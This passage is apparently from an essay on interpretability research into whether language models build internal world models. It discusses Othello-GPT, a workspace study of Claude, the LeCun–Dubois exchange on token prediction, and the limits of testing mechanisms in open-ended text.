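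Outside checks are just beginning. *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and its author does not think the study shows whether Claude has subjective experience. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the comparison with the brain. They had several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic before writing, and Anthropic's researchers changed their report partly in response to the questions, so the commentary is closer to a review than an independent replication.

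### Sixty-four squares and an open-ended world

Claims about an Othello board are unusually easy to confirm, because researchers know all 64 squares in advance and a short program can check a probe's output and the effect of an edit.

Nothing comparable exists for the world that ordinary text describes. If a researcher edits a model so that it places Paris in Italy, the currency should stay the same, since both countries use the euro, and the language of the street signs should probably change, but nobody can say what should happen to the history of the French Revolution. The country swaps in the workspace study avoid this problem by using a few questions with settled answers. They show that the model uses one representation for several purposes, but they don't test the rest of what it associates with France. Baselines are also harder to set. In Othello, researchers can calculate how well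 a predictor does without tracking flips, but nobody can calculate how much geography can be inferred from which words tend to appear together.

Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, argued in 2022 that predicting tokens cannot produce the structured representations that planning needs. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper, replies that this confuses a model's interface with its internal representation. He cites Othello-GPT, Karvonen's chess models and the Llama-2 maps as evidence that the world model is in the activations. He also argues that a language model is formally a world model already. Its state is the text so far, its only action is to add a token, and its transition rule is

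T(s, a) = s followed by a.

The formal argument shows very little. As Dubois acknowledges, the same rule describes a program that types random words, because T only appends a token and all the knowledge is in the choice of that token. His case therefore depends on evidence from inside the models, and the cleanest of it comes from board games. LeCun's claim is too strong if it means that training on tokens can never produce an internal state that a model uses, because Othello-GPT has such a state. But Othello moves determine the board completely, whereas text leaves out most of what happens in the world, so Othello-GPT doesn't show how much of the world a language model recovers.

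The line counter is part of a general-purpose model trained on open-ended text, yet the quantity it tracks is as easy to compute as the state of an Othello board. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks like this, which a model performs constantly and a program can check, because the mechanisms are likely to be clearer. They also say that the geometric approach works best for known continuous quantities and is hard to apply to concepts that nobody knows how to measure.

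Looking mainly where a program can check the answer is a sensible way to find mechanisms, but it tends to bias the sample of structures found in large models toward ones that resemble those in small models. Researchers could explain a quarter of the prompts they tried using attribution graphs, which gives a rough idea of the coverage so far, although they chose those prompts too.
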